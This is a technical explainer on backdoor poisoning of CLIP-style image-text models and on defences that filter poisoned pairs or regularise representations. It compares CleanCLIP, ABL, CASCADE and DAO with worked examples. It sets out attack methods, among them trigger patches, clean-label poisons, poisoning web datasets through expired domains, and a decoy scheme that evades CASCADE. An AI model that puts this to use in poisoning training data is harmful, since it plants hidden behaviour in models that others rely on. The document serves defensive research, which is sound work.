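# Backdoor defences for image-text models: filtering poisoned pairs compared with regularising representations

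## How a backdoor enters an image-text model, and the two kinds of defence

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model through its training data. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it gives the answer the attacker chose. Researchers first developed these attacks on image classifiers, for instance by adding a small checkerboard to some training images and changing their labels. Since 2021 they have extended them to models that learn from images and captions collected from the web, which nobody checks by hand.

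Researchers have developed two kinds of defence. A filter, or pair-level defence, scores every image-caption pair in the training data and removes or down-weights the suspicious ones. A representation-level defence changes the training objective so that the trigger loses its effect, without identifying which pairs the attacker altered.

### How CLIP learns

The standard image-text model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the inner product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point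 the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Training works on batches of N pairs. For each image, the model has to pick out its own caption among the N captions in the batch, and for each caption its own image. With $I_j$ and $T_j$ for the embeddings of the j-th image and caption, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

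Each fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct match. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP starts τ at 0.07 and adjusts it during training.

An invented batch has three pairs: a dog with "a dog on a beach", a car with "a red car", and a bunch of bananas with "a photo of a banana". If every correct match has similarity 0.3, every wrong one 0.1, and τ is 0.1, the correct match contributes $e^3 ≈ 20.1$ and each wrong one $e^1 ≈ 2.7$. The model therefore gives the correct match a probability of 20.1/25.5, or 0.79, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.24. All six terms are equal, so the loss of the batch is also 0.24. Real batches are far bigger. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time.

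A trained CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and embeds the captions. The predicted class is the one whose caption embedding is closest to the image's embedding. Nearly all experiments on backdoors in CLIP measure success this way, usually on ImageNet's thousand classes.

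### The anatomy of a poisoned pair

A poisoned pair is a training image and caption that an attacker has altered or chosen to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes one method. The attacker chooses a target class, such as banana, and pastes the same small patch on assorted unrelated images. The attacker then gives each image a caption about bananas and mixes the resulting pairs into the training data.

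To see what this does to the loss, replace the bananas in the batch above with a photograph of a deer that has the patch in one corner, and leave the caption as it was. The encoders have not yet learned anything about the patch, so the deer lies somewhat nearer to the dog caption than to the banana caption:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" | "a photo of a banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
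| car | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| deer with patch | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The batch loss rises from 0.24 to 0.63, and the poisoned pair's two terms make up 70% of it. The pair therefore strongly affects how the encoders are updated.

Training could bring the loss back down in several ways. The text encoder could move the banana caption towards deer, but that would raise the loss on every benign picture of a banana. The image encoder could memorise this one deer, but that wouldn't lower the loss on the next poisoned pair, which shows a bus or a church. All the poisoned images contain the patch, however. If the image encoder learns to map any image with the patch to the banana region, the deer's similarities become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the loss is 0.24 again. No benign pair contains the patch, so nothing else in the data penalises this shortcut.

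Carlini and Terzis pair the patched images with many different captions about the target so that training changes the image encoder. If an attacker used a single caption, training might change the text encoder instead and leave the image encoder untouched. When there are many captions, it is simpler for training to move the embeddings of the patched images than those of every caption.

The shortcut is visible in the embeddings. In a model that Carlini and Terzis backdoored, two arbitrary images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 without it. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) compared each of 500 images with a copy that had a faint pattern blended over the whole picture as the trigger. The similarity between image and copy was 0.8 in a clean model but 0.19 in the poisoned one, so the poisoned encoder discards most of what the picture shows when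 the trigger is present. The poisoned model put about 99% of triggered ImageNet images in the banana class and still classified untriggered ones as well as before.

In a clean-label (or label-consistent) poison, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already show the target, so the captions remain true. Bansal and colleagues put a trigger patch on 1,500 images whose captions already mentioned bananas, and the model classified 83.6% of triggered test images as bananas, compared with about 99% when the captions were false. A lower rate would be expected, since the encoder can match clean-label images to their captions by recognising the fruit and so depends less on the patch.

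### How few pairs suffice

Attacks on ordinary image classifiers usually require poisoning at least 1% of the training data. Carlini and Terzis poisoned only 0.01% of Conceptual Captions (CC3M, a public dataset of web images), or 300 of its 3 million pairs, and the model assigned about half of triggered images to the target class. On the same dataset, Bansal and colleagues reached 95.3% success with 75 poisoned pairs (0.0025%), 98.1% with 300 and 99.9% with 1,500.

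The two sets of results probably differ because of how the experiments were set up. Bansal and colleagues wrote their poisoned captions in the same form as the captions later used for zero-shot classification, whereas Carlini and Terzis used only captions they found in the dataset. Bansal and colleagues also trained for 64 passes over the data instead of 30, so even 75 poisoned pairs appeared 4,800 times in total during training.

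The number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis kept the number at 300 while varying the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, and the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened only once the dataset grew past a million. Diluting the poison with more web data is therefore a poor defence. Using a bigger model does not help either, since a model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. A 4 × 4 pixel patch in a 224 × 224 image was enough to create a backdoor, but a 2 × 2 patch was not. Putting the patch in the same place every time worked better when there were few poisoned pairs, while random placement gave a stronger backdoor above roughly 300.

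All this assumes that the attacker can get pairs into the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Large image-text datasets are mostly lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which images later users receive from it. For 60 dollars, the team could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million pairs.

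An attacker who exploits expired domains controls the images but not the captions, which the list already fixes. Carlini and colleagues worked around this by picking addresses whose captions already named the class they wanted. They swapped in 1,000 poisoned images on their own machines and trained a model on the result, which misclassified the chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. This was a targeted poisoning, which aims at one particular picture and uses no trigger, so it doesn't prove that a backdoor would have worked with the same share of poisoned images (0.00025%). They looked for signs that anyone had exploited expired domains in this way and found none. Publishing a cryptographic hash of every image prevents this attack, since a swapped image no longer matches its hash, but it doesn't protect against images that were already poisoned when the list was made.

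### Measuring attack and defence

Two measures describe a finished model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without a trigger, here usually zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. A defence should bring the ASR close to zero and leave clean accuracy unchanged. Starting clean accuracy differs a good deal between experiments. The models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch on CC3M reach only about 19%, while the public CLIP of the same architecture, trained on 400 million pairs, reaches 59.6%, so a loss of three points is much more serious for the CC3M models.

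Filters need their own performance measures because they output a score for each pair. AUROC is the chance that a filter scores a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate at full recall is the share of benign pairs that the filter flags when its threshold is low enough to catch every poisoned pair.

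AUROC and the false positive rate at full recall can give very different impressions of the same filter. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that flags pairs whose image and caption have low similarity. Against a simple patch trigger, its AUROC was a nearly perfect 0.996, but its false positive rate at full recall was 34%. On a dataset of 3 million pairs, catching every poisoned pair would mean discarding about a million good ones.

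The stricter measure deserves more attention because so few poisoned pairs are enough for an attack to succeed. If an attacker inserts 1,500 poisoned pairs and a filter catches 95% of them, 75 remain, which is the number Bansal and colleagues used to reach an attack success rate of 95%.

### What the defender holds

The possible defences depend on what the defender has access to. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, separate two cases. In data poisoning, the defender holds an untrusted dataset and runs the training. In training manipulation, the attacker trains the model and publishes it, and the victim downloads it. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CleanerCLIP*, draw a similar line between defenders who can reach the whole poisoned dataset and defenders who have only the poisoned model. They consider the second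 case more realistic, arguing that an attacker can't be sure of getting poison into a large training set but can easily fine-tune a public model on poisoned data and upload it again. The expired domains weaken the claim about large training sets, but the claim about fine-tuning holds. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the public CLIP on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and reached an ASR of 94.6% while losing about one point of clean accuracy.

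A third resource is clean data, a modest set of pairs that the defender has good reason to trust. A defender may have it alongside either the dataset or the model. Clean data is nearly essential for someone who has only a downloaded model, because they otherwise have nothing to retrain the model on.

A filter scores each pair in the untrusted dataset and uses the scores to select a smaller dataset, on which the defender trains. Some filters also need a reference encoder, a model trained on other data and believed clean, to supply the embeddings for scoring. Others take their scores from a model trained on the untrusted data itself. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for instance, uses each pair's loss during training. The defender does not have to know the trigger, the target class or the number of poisons, but must assume that poisoned pairs differ from benign ones in something the score measures,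 and by enough for a threshold to separate them. The form of this assumption varies between filters. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker writes captions from templates, and part of their filter relies on the resemblance between such captions. That resemblance may be missing when an attacker buys expired domains, because many different people wrote the captions.

A representation-level defence produces a model but does not identify the poisoned pairs. Some methods take a model that may be poisoned and fine-tune it on clean pairs, while others train on the whole untrusted dataset with a changed objective. The fine-tuning methods assume that the clean pairs are free of poison; Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from a copy of CC3M that they assumed was clean. Both kinds of method also assume that the link between trigger and target is more fragile than the ordinary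 links between images and words, so that training can break or prevent it while preserving the ordinary links. Because these defences leave the dataset unchanged, the next person to train on it faces the same problem, whereas a filter, as Huang and colleagues point out, can clean a dataset permanently.

### The 2026 survey and its example

*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, January 2026) compares the two kinds of defence using one example of each. The pair-level example is CleanCLIP, by Bansal and colleagues. Kuniyilh and Machacy write that CleanCLIP looks for pairs with abnormally high similarity between image and caption and gives them less weight during pretraining. They say this takes little computation, but an attacker can design triggers that evade it. The representation-level example is CleanerCLIP, by Xun and colleagues, which they describe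 as more robust, as needing more computation, and as also being part of pretraining.

CleanCLIP regularises representations rather than filtering poisoned pairs. After pretraining, it fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean pairs, using the contrastive loss plus a second loss that trains each encoder separately. It does not score, remove or down-weight any pair, and the fine-tuning data contains no poisoned pairs for a filter to find. When Bansal and colleagues used the same two losses during pretraining on poisoned data, the attack success rate stayed at 88% or higher for three of four attacks.

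CleanerCLIP is also a fine-tuning method. Xun and colleagues keep the whole CleanCLIP loss and add a term that uses captions with some words replaced, so the two methods hardly represent opposite approaches.

Other researchers have sorted these methods correctly. Huang and colleagues put CleanCLIP under robust training and treat the detection of poisoned samples as a separate category. Chen and colleagues list CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP where they compare finished models, and leave them out where they compare detectors, as they must, because neither method produces a score for a pair. The survey's description in fact comes closer to Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for pairs the model fits suspiciously well. Bansal and colleagues include it as a baseline, which may be where the confusion began. (The survey's reference list also credits CleanCLIP to the wrong authors.)

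The mistake affects the survey's conclusions. Kuniyilh and Machacy make three claims about the two kinds of defence, but they compare two fine-tuning methods, one built on the other. The claims may still be true, but they need evidence from real filters.

Pair-level defences depend, almost by definition, on visible anomalies in the poisoned pairs, so it matters how many kinds of poison leave one. The claim that representation-level defences work whatever the attack is doubtful as stated, since a defence that needs 100,000 trustworthy pairs and a fragile backdoor also relies on assumptions about the data and the attack.

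The survey claims that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, defeat filters more easily than they defeat changes to the representation. A fair test would attack each defence at its own weak point, using poisoned pairs that imitate natural ones against a filter, and triggers that survive further training against fine-tuning. Results against one of these attacks are little evidence of how a defence would perform against the other.

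The last claim is that filtering requires few resources and representation-level defence requires many. The difference is smaller than this suggests, even between the survey's own two examples. Xun and colleagues alter between 50 and 3,000 captions in each pass over a fine-tuning set of 500,000 pairs, and call their method lightweight. Using a real filter also means losing some benign pairs and training a new model on the pairs that are left, while fine-tuning requires clean data.

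## Filtering by mismatch between image and caption, or by training loss

The simplest filters remove pairs whose image and caption match badly, such as a picture of a deer with the caption "a photo of a banana". The defender embeds every image and caption with a reference encoder, computes the cosine similarity of each pair (usually called the CLIPScore), and removes the pairs below some threshold. Training loss is another simple signal. Models tend to learn a trigger quickly, so poisoned examples may have an unusually low loss. The two signals seem to contradict each other, because a low loss means that the image and caption match well.

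### Low similarity between image and caption

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) proposed similarity filtering against attacks that use no trigger. In one attack, they paired captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes so that searches for sheep would return aeroplanes. They added 125 such pairs (0.08% of the data) to Flickr-PASCAL, a merger of two captioned photo collections, and fine-tuned the public CLIP on it. In searches for sheep, the first aeroplane then ranked about second on average, compared with about 48th before fine-tuning.

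They scored the pairs with a public CLIP whose architecture differed from that of the model under attack. The cosine distance (one minus the similarity) was around 0.75 for benign pairs and around 0.85 for poisoned ones, so they removed every pair above 0.80. After fine-tuning on the remaining pairs, the highest-ranked aeroplane came 49th in the search results, and ordinary searches worked almost as well as with a clean model.

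Choosing the threshold is harder without knowing which pairs the attacker altered. Yang and colleagues suggest labelling a random sample by hand. But at a poisoning rate of 0.08%, a sample of a thousand pairs contains fewer than one poisoned pair on average, so the labels mostly show where the benign pairs lie.

Benign pairs from the web are also often mismatched. In CC3M, Huang and colleagues found pictures that show only the words "this image is no longer available", still paired with their original captions. A similarity filter scores these pairs as low as any poisoned pair. This is why the filter's false positive rate at full recall is so high despite its nearly perfect AUROC. Most poisoned pairs have very low similarity, but the few best-matched ones score in the same range as many benign pairs with mediocre captions.

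### Low training loss

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with nine different attacks and tracked the loss as image classifiers trained on it. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in all nine cases, and in six the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two passes over the data. They explain that a trigger has to be easy to learn, or the attack would need far more poisoned images. The loss also fell faster for stronger attacks.

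Simply removing the images with the lowest loss works poorly, because some poisoned images keep a high loss and many clean ones soon reach a low one. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap with what they call local gradient ascent. For the first 20 of 100 passes, they replace the usual loss ℓ with

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell\right],\qquad \gamma=0.5$$

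Training lowers an image's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but below that threshold the sign of the loss flips and training pushes it back up. The loss on clean images ends up hovering around 0.5, whereas the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that the flip fails to hold it there. Li and colleagues then isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, all of the isolated images were poisoned, compared with 26% when the sign was not flipped.

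Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) keeps these images and trains on the full dataset for another 60 passes. In the last 20, it raises the loss on the isolated images so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and target. When the trigger was a small grid pattern, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 3%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. When Li and colleagues instead discarded the isolated 1% and retrained, the success rate remained at 100%, because nine tenths of the poisoned images were still in the dataset.

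The proportions are reversed in an image-text dataset. If the attacker poisons 0.01% of the pairs and the defender isolates 1%, at least 99% of the isolated pairs are benign, even if every poisoned pair is among them. Unlearning the isolated pairs would then mostly undo what the model learned from benign data. Discarding them would still work if the poisoned pairs had low enough loss to be among them.

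Huang and colleagues tested this ranking on CLIP, treating pairs with the lowest average loss over the first ten of 30 passes as the most likely to be poisoned. Against a patch trigger the AUROC was 0.279, meaning that a random poisoned pair had a lower loss than a random benign one only 28% of the time. Removing the pairs with the highest loss would have worked better. For other attacks on the same architecture, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.64, not much better than guessing.

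### Why the sign of the anomaly changes

A poisoned pair can look badly matched or unusually well matched, depending on the model that scores it. In the previous section's invented batch of dog, car and deer, benign pairs had a similarity of 0.3 and a loss of about 0.24. A reference encoder that was never trained on the patch gives the deer and the banana caption a similarity of 0.1 and a loss of 1.32, so the pair stands out as a bad match. The suspect model gives the same values at the start of training, because it hasn't yet been trained on the patch either.

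Suppose the suspect model then learns to place any image with the patch very close to the banana captions, at a similarity of 0.5. The pair's loss falls to 0.04, well below that of the benign pairs. A filter that used this model to remove badly matched pairs would now keep the poisoned pair as one of the best matched in the dataset. The filter described in Kuniyilh and Machacy's survey, which removes pairs with abnormally high similarity, would need a model that has already learned the backdoor. With a clean reference encoder, it would remove the pairs with the most accurate captions and keep the poisoned one.

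*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of scorer to image classifiers. The method computes the loss of each image's label under a public CLIP and again under the suspect model after five passes. Images with false labels have a high loss under CLIP, while clean-label poisons look normal under CLIP but have a low loss under the suspect model. The method flags images that are extreme on either score. Even with a CLIP that had 7.5% accuracy, the attack success rate was only 0.7%, though the method also includes an unlearning step. A reference encoder may therefore not need to be very accurate, as long as it hasn't learned the attacker's trigger.

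The change of sign over time also helps explain ABL's result on CLIP. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, since a pair's contrastive loss depends on the other pairs in the batch. But noise alone would push the AUROC towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. A more likely cause is that the average includes the early passes, when the model has not yet learned the trigger and the poisoned pairs still have a high loss.

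Poisoned pairs can also have a higher contrastive loss than many benign pairs even when the model has learned the trigger perfectly. In a classifier's training set, all poisoned images share one label, so the loss on every one of them can reach zero. In CLIP, if two poisoned pairs land in the same batch, both images lie near both banana captions, and the model cannot tell from the images which caption belongs to which. It can then give the correct match a probability of at most one half, for a loss of 0.69. With 0.1% poisoning and batches of 1,024, as in most of Huang and colleagues' tests, each poisoned pair shares a batch with about one other on average.

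### CASCADE step by step

Chen and colleagues designed CASCADE to distinguish poisoned pairs from benign pairs with bad captions. The method starts from the mismatch between image and caption and adds a second signal, the resemblance between the attacker's captions. It needs pre-trained CLIP and image-captioning models, but no clean subset of the data.

**The consistency score.** CASCADE first embeds the image and its caption with CLIP and takes their similarity, $\kappa^{\text{orig}}$. Part of the captioning model then turns the image embedding into an embedding of the caption that the image ought to have. The similarity between the image and this generated caption is $\kappa^{\text{gen}}$, and the score is the gap between the two:

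$$\Delta=\left|\kappa^{\text{gen}}-\kappa^{\text{orig}}\right|$$

The generated caption serves as a baseline for each image. A blurred photograph with a true caption might have a similarity of only 0.15, low enough that a CLIPScore filter might remove it. But if the generated caption reaches only 0.18, the gap is 0.03 and the pair looks benign. For the deer, the generated caption might reach 0.3 and the banana caption 0.1, a gap of 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) The baseline does not help with pictures that have wrong captions, such as the "no longer available" images.

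CASCADE next fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the scores of the whole dataset. The scores in the Gaussian with the lowest mean should come mostly from benign pairs. CASCADE accepts a pair as benign if the probability that its score came from this Gaussian exceeds 0.8. A single Gaussian separated benign from poisoned pairs much less well, with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8.

**The reference set.** The 100 pairs with the largest gaps become the suspected poisons. All pairs in neither group go to a second stage, which uses only their captions.

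**The caption-similarity score.** The second stage relies on the attacker's use of templates, which gives the poisoned captions similar embeddings. For a caption t and a set S of suspected captions, the score is one minus the average cosine similarity:

$$A(t;S)=1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t'\in S}\cos(t,t')$$

A low score means the caption resembles the suspect captions. A benign pair about bananas also has such a caption, so it is kept only if the first stage has already accepted it.

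**The conformal p-value.** The last step turns this score into a decision by conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new case among reference cases without assuming any particular distribution. CASCADE computes the score $\alpha_i$ of each of the 100 suspected captions against the other 99, and the score α of the new caption against all 100. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\}}{101}$$

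If 60 of the suspected captions are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 61/101, or 0.60, and the new caption is typical of the group. If only two are, p is 3/101, or 0.03. The defender chooses a level ε, such as 0.05, and CASCADE accepts the pair as benign if p is at most ε. In anomaly detection, a low p-value usually marks a sample as suspect, but here it marks the pair as benign because the reference group consists of suspected poisons.

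### The guarantee and its assumption

Chen and colleagues prove that a poisoned pair has a probability of at most ε of passing the conformal test as benign. The proof assumes that the new poisoned pair and the 100 reference pairs are exchangeable, meaning that they behave like draws from the same source and every ordering of their scores is equally likely. The new pair is then equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks, and the chance of a rank low enough to pass is at most ε.

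The guarantee limits how many poisoned pairs pass the filter, but not how many benign pairs the filter discards. It also does not cover poisoned pairs that the Gaussian mixture accepted as benign in the first stage.

The test also has a minimum usable ε. With 100 reference pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so the test accepts nothing when ε is below about 1%. In a dataset with 16,500 poisoned pairs, even the strictest usable level allows an average of 163 to pass, and at ε = 0.05 the bound is about 800. Both are well above the 75 pairs that were enough for Bansal and colleagues. A larger reference set would lower this minimum but would also contain more benign pairs.

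Exchangeability holds only approximately. CASCADE picks the reference pairs because their gaps are the largest in the dataset, so they are not a random sample of the poisons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the approximation is good enough if nearly all of the reference pairs are truly poisoned. For the eight attacks they checked, between 92% and 98% of the 100 pairs were. (There is also a small asymmetry in the scores, since each reference caption is compared with 99 others and the new caption with 100.)

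A few benign captions in the reference set mainly cause the filter to discard good data. They don't closely resemble the other suspects, so they score high, which raises the p-value of every new caption. If five of the 100 are ordinary benign captions, the p-value of another benign caption is spread roughly evenly from 1/101 to 6/101. At ε = 0.05, the filter would then flag about one benign caption in six.

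### Detection on CC3M

Chen and colleagues compared filters on CC3M with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. Their nine attacks included a patch, a blended image, a warp, a striped pattern, and Yang and colleagues' mismatched pairs, which have no trigger. The last column of the table applies each average to 3.3 million pairs, roughly the size of CC3M.

| Filter | Average false positive rate at full recall | Range over the nine attacks | Average AUROC | Benign pairs discarded |
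|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 5.79% | 3.2–15.4% | 0.987 | 190,000 |
| CLIPScore | 45.84% | 29.1–64.8% | 0.961 | 1.5 million |
| ABL | 80.30% | 57.2–99.5% | 0.581 | 2.6 million |

CASCADE performs much better than a plain similarity threshold. Its AUROC was 0.9999 on seven attacks, and the two exceptions were a clean-label attack and BadCLIP, which optimises the trigger.

Even with a false positive rate of 5.79%, most of the pairs that the filter flags are benign, because few pairs are poisoned. Of 3.3 million pairs, 16,500 are poisoned and about 3,283,500 are benign. The filter flags about 190,000 of the benign pairs, so only 8% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. If the attacker planted 75 pairs and the false positive rate stayed the same, the defender would discard about 2,500 benign pairs for each poisoned one.

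The measure also depends on a threshold set by the worst-hidden poisoned pair, which a defender can't find without knowing which pairs are poisoned. Chen and colleagues separately report that CASCADE caught between 98.2% and 100% of poisoned pairs in five of the attacks, at the same poisoning rate. At 98.2%, about 290 of the 16,500 poisoned pairs remain in the dataset. That could be enough for a backdoor, although Chen and colleagues found no working one in the models they trained after filtering for these five attacks.

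Some of the baseline figures in this comparison are unreliable. The table lists an average false positive rate of 7.85% for the baseline DAO, a detector from Huang and colleagues that looks for isolated embeddings. On BadNets, the patch attack, it lists DAO with a false positive rate of 2.06% at full recall and an AUROC of 0.953, which can't both be right. At that false positive rate, 97.94% of benign pairs score below every poisoned pair, so the AUROC must be at least 0.979. The row for the Blended attack has the same problem. Its false positive rate of 3.33% implies an AUROC of at least 0.967, but the table lists 0.845.

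The source of the numbers may explain this. Chen and colleagues write that they re-implemented the baselines under the same settings, but 17 of the baseline values exactly match figures published by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues measured false positive rates at 95% recall, with poisoning rates of 0.01% to 0.1%. The matching AUROCs for DAO come from a vision transformer, but Chen and colleagues say they used a ResNet-50. For DAO on a ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.999 against the same attacks.

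This matters most for the comparison with DAO, where CASCADE's lead is small and may not exist. The conclusion about ABL still holds, because a false positive rate can only rise when the filter must catch more poisoned pairs. None of the CLIPScore figures are among the matches.

### Small attacks and several targets

CASCADE's second stage works only if the reference set contains enough poisoned pairs to show what the attacker's captions look like. CASCADE caught at least 98% of the poisoned pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the lowest that Chen and colleagues tested. But at that rate CC3M contains about 9,900 poisoned pairs, 130 times as many as Bansal and colleagues needed for their attack.

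An attack with 75 poisoned pairs could not fill a reference set of 100 even if the first stage ranked them all at the top, which it probably would not. For the Blended attack, at a poisoning rate that corresponds to 16,500 pairs, the 400 pairs with the largest gaps included 330 poisoned and 70 benign ones. With 75 poisoned pairs and the same distribution of scores, the same cut-off would select one or two poisoned pairs and the 70 benign ones. A reference set of 100 would then contain about two poisoned pairs.

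The other 98 captions could be about anything, so a caption's similarity to them would barely indicate whether it was about bananas. The guarantee would no longer apply, because the reference pairs and the remaining poisons would come from different sources. The defender could not detect this failure from the output, because CASCADE flags 100 suspects even in a clean dataset.

Chen and colleagues deliberately contaminated a reference set with benign pairs. With ten poisoned and 40 benign captions, the AUROC against the patch attack was still 0.92, so detection can work well with only a few poisoned examples. A set with two poisoned captions in a hundred is well outside what they tested. A smaller reference set might help against some attacks, since for most of them all of the top 50 pairs were poisoned. It would also raise the floor of the guarantee to about 2%.

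Poisoned captions can also be harder to detect when an attacker has several targets, because the caption score averages over the whole reference set. If captions about the same target have a similarity of 0.8 and all other captions 0.2, a poisoned caption has an average similarity of 0.8 to the reference set when there is one target. The average falls to 0.4 with three equal groups and 0.26 with ten, which is close to the 0.2 of a benign caption. Chen and colleagues tested two and three targets (banana, aeroplane and volcano), and the AUROC was at least 0.98 in both cases. The score evidently works with three targets, but the arithmetic suggests that it would eventually fail as more were added. An obvious remedy would be to compare each caption with its nearest suspects instead of using the average.

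Unequal groups could be worse, because an attacker could use one as a decoy for another. The attacker might plant several hundred pairs about aeroplanes, with captions that fit their images as badly as possible, and a smaller number of better-matched pairs about bananas. The aeroplane pairs would fill the reference set, and the banana captions would look benign because they do not resemble captions about aeroplanes. The defender would then remove the aeroplane pairs and keep the banana pairs. Chen and colleagues' tests with several targets do not include such a decoy, and the exchangeability assumption rules it out.

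## Filtering by isolation in the embedding space

CASCADE needs many poisoned pairs because it detects the attacker's captions by their similarity to one another. Huang and colleagues' filter works best when poisoned pairs are rare. It flags images whose embeddings lie unusually far from those of other images, regardless of whether their captions fit.

The defender first trains a CLIP model on the whole untrusted dataset, so the model also learns the backdoor. The defender then uses this model to embed the images and scores each image by comparing its embedding with those of the other images in a random batch. The defender removes the pairs with the highest scores, discards the model and trains a new one on the remaining pairs. Although the scores come from the model's representations, the method is a filter rather than a representation-level defence because its output is a list of pairs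 to remove. It needs neither clean data nor a reference encoder.

### Why a poisoned image is isolated

The backdoored encoder places the deer with the patch near other patched images instead of among other animals. In the full dataset these images form a tight cluster, so the deer has many near neighbours.

Most of that cluster is missing from a random batch. If 0.1% of the pairs are poisoned, a batch of 1,024 contains about one of them, and at 0.01% nine batches in ten contain none. The deer's nearest neighbours in the batch are then images of unrelated things, all far away. Pictures of real bananas are also scarce in a batch, so the deer would have few close neighbours even if the encoder placed it beside them.

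The batches have to be random for this to work. Pairs that an attacker planted through one expired domain might be next to each other in the dataset's list, so a defender who took batches in that order could put the whole cluster into one batch.

### Three ways to score isolation

The simplest score is the distance k-dist(q) from an image q to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. It is large for isolated images, but also for benign images in sparse regions of the embedding space.

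**Simplified local outlier factor (SLOF).** This score compares the distance with the same distance for each of the image's neighbours. With $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ for the k nearest neighbours of q,

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

An image scores about 1 if it is as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, and 3 if it is three times as far.

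**Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO).** The same ratio of distances can mean very different things depending on how the data spread out locally. On a flat surface, the number of points within a distance r grows with r², so a point three times as far from its neighbours lies in a region 3² = 9 times less dense. If the points spread out in ten directions, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. DAO therefore raises each ratio to the power of the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many directions the data fill around that neighbour:

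$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

$$\mathrm{LID}(o)=\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\in \mathrm{NN}_k(o)}\log\frac{\mathrm{dist}(o,p)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{-1}$$

SLOF is the special case in which every LID equals 1.

As an example, let k = 3 and suppose each neighbour of the deer has its three nearest neighbours at distances 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. Each neighbour's k-dist is then 0.30, and the ratios inside the logarithm are 0.5, 0.67 and 1. The logarithms sum to −1.10, so the LID is 3/1.10, or 2.73. If the deer's third-nearest neighbour is at distance 0.90, the ratio of the deer's k-dist to each neighbour's is 3, and the DAO score is $3^{2.73}$, about 20. The table compares the deer with two benign images. All the distances are invented.

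| Image | Its k-dist | k-dist of its neighbours | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary benign image | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| benign image in a sparse region | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| deer with patch | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 20 |

SLOF and DAO can separate the last two rows, but the k-th neighbour distance can't. A filter uses only the ranking, so DAO's larger numbers are not an advantage in themselves. DAO and SLOF would rank these three images identically if the LID were the same everywhere, but their rankings can differ when it varies. For example, a ratio of 1.5 gives a DAO score of 58 where the LID is 10, while a ratio of 3 gives a score of 9 where the LID is 2.

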